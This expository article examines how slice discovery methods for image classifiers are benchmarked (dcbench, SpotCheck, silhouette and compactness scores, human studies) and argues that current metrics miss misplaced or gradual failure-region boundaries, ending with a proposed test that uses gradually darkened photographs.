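Researchers usually test a slice discovery method by planting an error slice in a data set, so that they know which images the method should find, and comparing those images with the ones it returns. The most common measure counts only the ten images that the method ranks highest. These usually come from the middle of a region, so the test may not reveal a badly placed edge.

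### How dcbench plants slices

dcbench, a public collection of these tests, comes from Eyuboglu and colleagues. Each test, called a setting, contains images, a trained classifier and labels that mark the planted slices. The method searches one set of images, and the researchers score it on another.

Eyuboglu and colleagues plant the three kinds of slice described earlier: rare subclasses, subclasses in which up to 30% of the labels are wrong, and correlation slices. For a correlation slice, they select images so that the class and another feature have a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8. The slice is the set of images that do not follow that correlation.

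Suppose that half of 10,000 faces should be smiling and half should wear glasses. For a correlation of 0.6, the data set needs 4,000 faces with both, 4,000 with neither, and 1,000 of each mismatched kind. (The published formula uses μ(1 − μ) as the standard deviation of a feature with mean μ, but that is the variance. If the code does the same, the correlation in this example would be 0.15 instead of 0.6.)

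Some planted slices are not failure regions. Yu and colleagues found several slices in the public settings on which the classifier did better than it did overall. Noisy labels may partly explain this. If 30% of a subclass is mislabeled, the correct class is still the best guess for those images because most of the labels are right. A method could score well by finding such a slice even though the classifier is reliable there. Yu and colleagues therefore score only the worst slice in each setting.

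Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulate classifiers, which lets them choose the error rates. For natural images, the simulated classifier gets 60% of the images inside the slice wrong and 25% of those outside. If a share s(z) of the images at position z belongs to the slice, the local error rate is

r(z) = 0.25 + 0.35 × s(z)

The error rate jumps at the slice's labeled edge, but it changes gradually in an embedding that mixes images in the slice with other images. These settings therefore contain fuzzy boundaries, although the usual score doesn't measure how well a method locates them.

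### What precision-at-10 leaves out

Precision-at-10 is the share of a method's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the planted slice. If a method returns several groups, the group that best matches each planted slice counts. Average precision uses the whole ranking. It averages the precision at the rank of each slice member, so it reaches 100% only if every member ranks above every image outside the slice.

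Suppose a planted slice contains 100 of 1,000 test images, and four methods each put ten of its members at the top of their rankings. The first three methods rank all the images perfectly and differ only in where they stop. The fourth spreads the other 90 members evenly over ranks 11 to 500.

| Method | Images returned | Precision-at-10 | Average precision | Returned images in the slice | Slice members returned |
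|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edge | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Edge too narrow | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Edge too wide | 500 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Too wide, with a poor ranking | 500 | 100% | 32% | 20% | 100% |

Precision-at-10 is the same for all four methods. Average precision is lower for the poor ranking but the same for the first three methods, because it depends only on the order of the images and not on the cutoff. The last two columns reveal the misplaced edges if both are reported. Konforti and colleagues report precision for the whole returned group as well as for its top ten images, which would reveal an edge that is too wide but not one that is too narrow.

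A boundary drawn too narrowly can mislead people. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* cites published examples from Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues. When the planted slice was "people wearing glasses", the images shown were of men wearing glasses, and when it was "smiling people", they were of smiling women. All of these images belong to their planted slices, so precision is perfect, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier has a gender bias.

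Precision still has practical advantages. Zhang and colleagues note that recall, the share of a slice that a method finds, depends on the rule for matching returned groups to true slices. Precision among the top images also suits an auditor who plans to look at only ten pictures, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the next photograph needs a human check.

### Scores on dcbench

In 2022, Domino found 36% of the planted slices in 1,235 settings, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. Most settings used natural images, but 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. On rare and noisy-label slices of natural images, Domino's average precision-at-10 was 63.9%, about twice that of GEORGE, the next-best method.

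Domino also picks a description for each slice from thousands of phrases. The top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of noisy-label slices. Domino picks the phrase using the slice's weighted average embedding, so it can name a slice correctly even if it puts the slice's edge far from the true one.

Yu and colleagues later compared their method, MCSD, with three others on the 886 publicly available natural-image settings. Of these, 520 have correlation slices, 118 have rare slices and 248 have noisy-label slices. Each cell below lists precision-at-10, then average precision.

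| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% / 40.3% | 61.1% / 52.4% | 60.6% / 38.4% |
| Domino | 36.2% / 29.9% | 52.5% / 37.7% | 51.7% / 31.3% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% / 28.9% | 28.7% / 16.4% | 43.2% / 22.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% / 21.8% | 18.1% / 14.3% | 29.4% / 18.8% |

These appear to be the latest scores on those settings. CB-SLICE, a newer method from Konforti and colleagues, can't be run on them as they stand because it needs a classifier that predicts named concepts, and dcbench's classifiers don't.

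MCSD scores highest on every measure, but on average about 40% to 50% of its top ten images are wrong. Its precision falls by one to three percentage points between the top 10 and the top 25. Its average precision is lower by 7 points for correlation slices, 9 for rare slices and 22 for noisy-label slices, so most of the decline must come further down the ranking. For the other three methods, this gap is also largest on noisy-label slices.

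We would expect this pattern if the methods found the middle of a slice but missed examples further out. But average precision also falls when a method misses a separate cluster containing part of the slice, even if it places the edge of the main cluster correctly.

The planted slice may also differ from the failure region. Suppose the classifier fails on only half of a 100-image slice, and a method ranks those 50 images first. This method has found the failure region exactly. If the other 50 slice images are spread evenly among the remaining 950 images, its precision-at-10 is 100%, but its average precision is only about 60% because it left out images that the classifier gets right.

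### Sharp edges in SpotCheck

SpotCheck, the test introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, measures both precision and recall. It generates simple pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text, and trains a network to detect whether a square is present. Each feature has two possible values, such as blue or orange for color, solid or striped for pattern, and plain or speckled for the background.

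A planted slice is a combination of five to seven feature values, and every training image with that combination gets the wrong label. Each of the 100 configurations has one to three planted slices. The trained networks classified about 99% of the images outside the slices correctly and almost none of those inside. No image is partly inside a slice, so the edges are sharp by design.

A returned group counts towards a planted slice if at least 80% of its images belong to that slice. The method has found the slice if its qualifying groups together contain at least 80% of the slice's members. For a slice of 100 images, non-overlapping groups must include at least 80 members and at most 125 images. A method can therefore misplace the edge only slightly and still meet both thresholds. If images filled a ball evenly, including 25% more of them would increase the radius by 12% in two dimensions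 and by only 1% in 23.

The results from tuning Spotlight suggest that the test responds to the position of the edge. On 20 separate configurations, Spotlight found 88% of the slices when its minimum region size was 1% or 2% of the images, but only 49% at 0.5% and 48% at 4%. Many of the regions it returned with the 0.5% and 4% minimums may still have had the right images at their centre.

The next table gives the main results. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that match no planted slice.

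| Method | Slices found, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Slices found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

An appendix to the paper examines the synthetic slices that each method missed. Spotlight drew the edges too tightly for many of the images in the slices it missed: 46% were in groups that were pure enough but covered too little of the slice, and it did not return another 13% at all. For PlaneSpot, 42% of the images were in groups with too many outsiders, and 57% were in groups that merged two or more synthetic slices.

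PlaneSpot's clustering step, rather than its embedding, usually caused the merging. In eight of the ten configurations where PlaneSpot merged slices most, the slices were easy to tell apart by eye on the two-dimensional map that the clustering step takes as input.

The last column of the table comes from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Networks learned to detect animals, vehicles or furniture from training images in which some groups, such as zebras or elephants with people, had the wrong labels. The networks didn't always learn the planted mistake, so the paper includes only the 65 of 90 configurations in which the network detected objects at least 20 percentage points less often inside each planted slice than outside it.

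Every method found far fewer slices in photographs, even though the thresholds for precision and recall were only 50%. At those thresholds, a method counts as finding a 100-image slice if it returns 50 of the slice's images and 50 others. The test is therefore much less sensitive to where the method places the slice's edge.

More gradual edges could explain some of the drop, but several other things also changed. Photographs are more varied, and the methods' settings were harder to tune. The networks probably also had weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding those. Because of these unplanted weaknesses, the paper also could not calculate a false discovery rate for the photographs. Domino overtook Spotlight partly because it uses CLIP, which probably suits photographs better than drawings of squares.

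The paper also tried to plant weaker slices in the synthetic images. When half the labels in a slice were flipped at random, the intended weakness appeared in 36 of 50 configurations. With 30% flipped, dcbench's upper limit, it appeared in only five. When the training set left the slice out entirely, it never appeared, because the networks classified the unfamiliar combinations about as well as the rest. Weak failures are therefore hard to plant by changing labels, and so is a gradual edge.

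### Scores that need no planted slice

When the true slices are unknown, researchers often score how tightly a group is clustered. Yu and colleagues define manifold compactness as the average number of links from each group member to other members, using the same ten neighbour links per image as MCSD. In CelebA, manifold compactness rose whenever they narrowed a group, for example from all blond people to blond men, whereas the variance of the embeddings sometimes rose when it should have fallen.

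Manifold compactness is a poor guide to where a group should end. Setting it beside the earlier accuracy figures for MCSD's slice of blond people shows why:

| Share of images in the slice | Accuracy | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| 10% | 48.9% | 8.07 |
| 15% | 49.4% | 7.60 |
| 20% | 56.6% | 7.40 |
| 30% | 67.7% | 7.54 |

As the slice grew to six times its original size, accuracy doubled but compactness fell by only 7%. One reason is that links are more likely to fall within a larger group. A group containing every image would have the highest possible score, 10. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing methods at the same group size, but this also removes differences in where the methods would have drawn the edge. MCSD also has an advantage in these comparisons because it searches directly for compact groups.

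Konforti and colleagues use a similar idea to rank slices for human review. Before a penalty for small slices, half of the score depends on how closely the embeddings of a slice's images point in the same direction as its centre, and half on whether the classifier makes the same mistake on those images. A slice with a long, gradual fringe would tend to rank lower than a compact one, even if the fringe contained many errors.

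The silhouette score compares clusters with one another. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster and b its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. The image's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score is the average over all images. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and negative if images tend to be closer to another cluster than to their own.

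A method can raise its silhouette score by leaving out the images between clusters. In the earlier example of ten images at positions 1 to 10 on a line, splitting the line down the middle gives a score of 0.56. Leaving out positions 4 to 7 raises it to 0.81. The four omitted images include three of the five errors and one correct answer, so the higher score comes from discarding the part of the line where correct and failing images begin to mix.

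Alblas and colleagues chose the clustering method and settings that gave the highest silhouette score on their dog photographs. The resulting clustering scored 0.67 but left 53% of the photographs unclustered. Clustering their images of military vehicles from Ukraine gave a score of 0.83, but those clusters mostly grouped the images by source video. The researchers say that the score does not represent how useful the clusters are.

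A faithful grouping can also get a low score. Grouping the dogs by breed scored 0.64 in the original embedding, but −0.13 after each breed's average embedding was subtracted. The dogs' breeds had not changed, but the embedding now mostly reflected other things, such as the surroundings.

### Blur, snow and severity

Alblas and colleagues also altered the dog photographs to make the classifier fail. They gave each of the 887 test images one of five alterations: motion blur, snow, rain, a blacked-out strip or a set of black bars. They chose the severity at random from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%.

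Their method sorted all the altered images into three clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.87. Snow and rain formed one cluster, blur and the blacked-out strip formed another, and nearly all the images with bars formed the third. Severity did not affect which cluster an image joined. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can detect even subtle alterations.

Grouping images of different severities in one cluster is a weakness for finding the edge of a failure region. A little snow should do less harm than a lot, so each cluster probably includes both images that the classifier mostly gets right and images that it nearly always gets wrong. The study gives accuracy only for the altered images as a whole, so the figures in this example are invented. If accuracy were 80%, 50%, 20% and 2% at the four severities, the average would be 38%. Applying the average error rate of 62% to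 the mildest images would overestimate their error rate by 42 percentage points. Clusters can have an excellent silhouette score and still lead to this mistake, because the score is calculated without using severity or errors.

The descriptions didn't identify an edge either. A generative model described the clusters with terms such as "noise-overlay", "vertical occlusion" and "blur", which fit the alterations but didn't indicate their strength. It also described the cluster of blurred and partly blacked-out images as "indoor", though many of them were not.

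Some descriptions of the military vehicle clusters were nearly interchangeable. The model described one cluster as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and another as "angle, lighting, color, background, occlusion". The two share four of their five terms, but the classifier's accuracy was 44% on the first and 82% on the second. The first description also didn't mention the footage's low quality. When the researchers combined three military data sets, they got 22 clusters, most of them drawn from a single data set, and terms such as "low resolution" and "occluded" kept recurring.

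### What people infer from a slice

People who look at a slice have to decide how far its pattern extends. In the student study described earlier, Johnson and colleagues asked three people to describe the weakness behind each slice, so they could compare the conclusions different people drew from the same images.

All three students described the same group for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For one of these slices, they all wrote that the model struggled with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. Two students chosen at random would therefore agree about a slice around 40% of the time. Even a perfectly placed boundary would be of limited use if readers each understood it to be in a different place.

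The students found more of a pattern in these slices than in random errors. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images, compared with 9 of 20 for random errors. But 30% of the descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices fitted fewer than 10 images.

The study provides little evidence about the edges of failure regions, because both the slices and the checks concentrated on typical images. The students saw only the 20 highest-ranked images in each slice, and several asked to see more. To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank other photographs by how well they matched it, then labelled up to 40 suitable ones from near the top. A description such as "giraffes far from the camera" could pass this check based on the most distant giraffes, even if the model had no trouble with giraffes at medium range.

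The students' descriptions were predictions about whole groups. Asking them to predict whether the model would succeed on a particular new picture would have tested their idea of the boundary more directly. Johnson and colleagues know of only a few studies that check people's conclusions. In an earlier study of Barlow, data scientists used its groups to form hypotheses about a classifier, but nobody tested the hypotheses.

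### A proposed test with a known gradient

None of these tests measures the width of a boundary. The following design is a proposal for one that would.

A test of this kind needs images whose true local error rate is known on both sides of the failure region's edge. Mislabeling training data is a poor way to create such images. If the share of wrong labels rose gradually from 0% to 100% across a region, an ideal classifier would switch its answer where the share passed 50%, so the failure region would have a sharp edge despite the gradual change in labels.

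Altering photographs gradually should work better. Researchers could darken photographs in 20 steps and run a real classifier on 1,000 of them at each step, which would measure each error rate with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. They would then give a slice discovery method a few thousand other photographs, each darkened by a random, undisclosed number of steps, and have it estimate an error rate for each photograph. If the method returned only groups, each photograph would get its group's error rate.

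The first score would be the average difference between the estimated and measured error rates. The second would compare the estimated and measured widths of the boundary, for instance from an error rate of 20% to one of 60%. The test should also include an alteration with a sharp boundary, so that a method couldn't score well by always reporting a gradual one. One candidate would be the cartoon style in *CNS-Bench*, where most failures began at about the same strength.

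The two error curves used earlier show how the first score would work. Suppose a method correctly puts the edge at 5 but reports an error rate of 5% everywhere below it and 80% everywhere above. With images spread evenly from 0 to 10, its estimates would be off by an average of 1 percentage point on the steep curve (w = 0.1) and 10 points on the gradual one (w = 1). If the planted slice were all the images above 5 and the method ranked images by position, its precision-at-10 would be 100% on both curves.

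A version that takes less work could use simulated errors. dcbench's simulated classifiers make errors at a rate that depends on whether an image belongs to a slice. The rate could instead depend on the image's position in an embedding and follow any curve the researchers chose. The researchers would then know the true error rates exactly. However, the test would favour methods that used the same embedding, and the images in the region might share no feature that a person could name.

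Darkened photographs are a limited test because they vary along one known scale, while a natural failure region can have several causes. A method that does well on them can follow a gradual boundary, but it may not find one in ordinary photographs.

People could take a version of the same test. After studying a slice, they would see new photographs from every step and predict which ones the classifier would get wrong. Someone who had learned only that the classifier "fails on dark photographs" would probably do well on the lightest and darkest steps and much worse on the steps in between.
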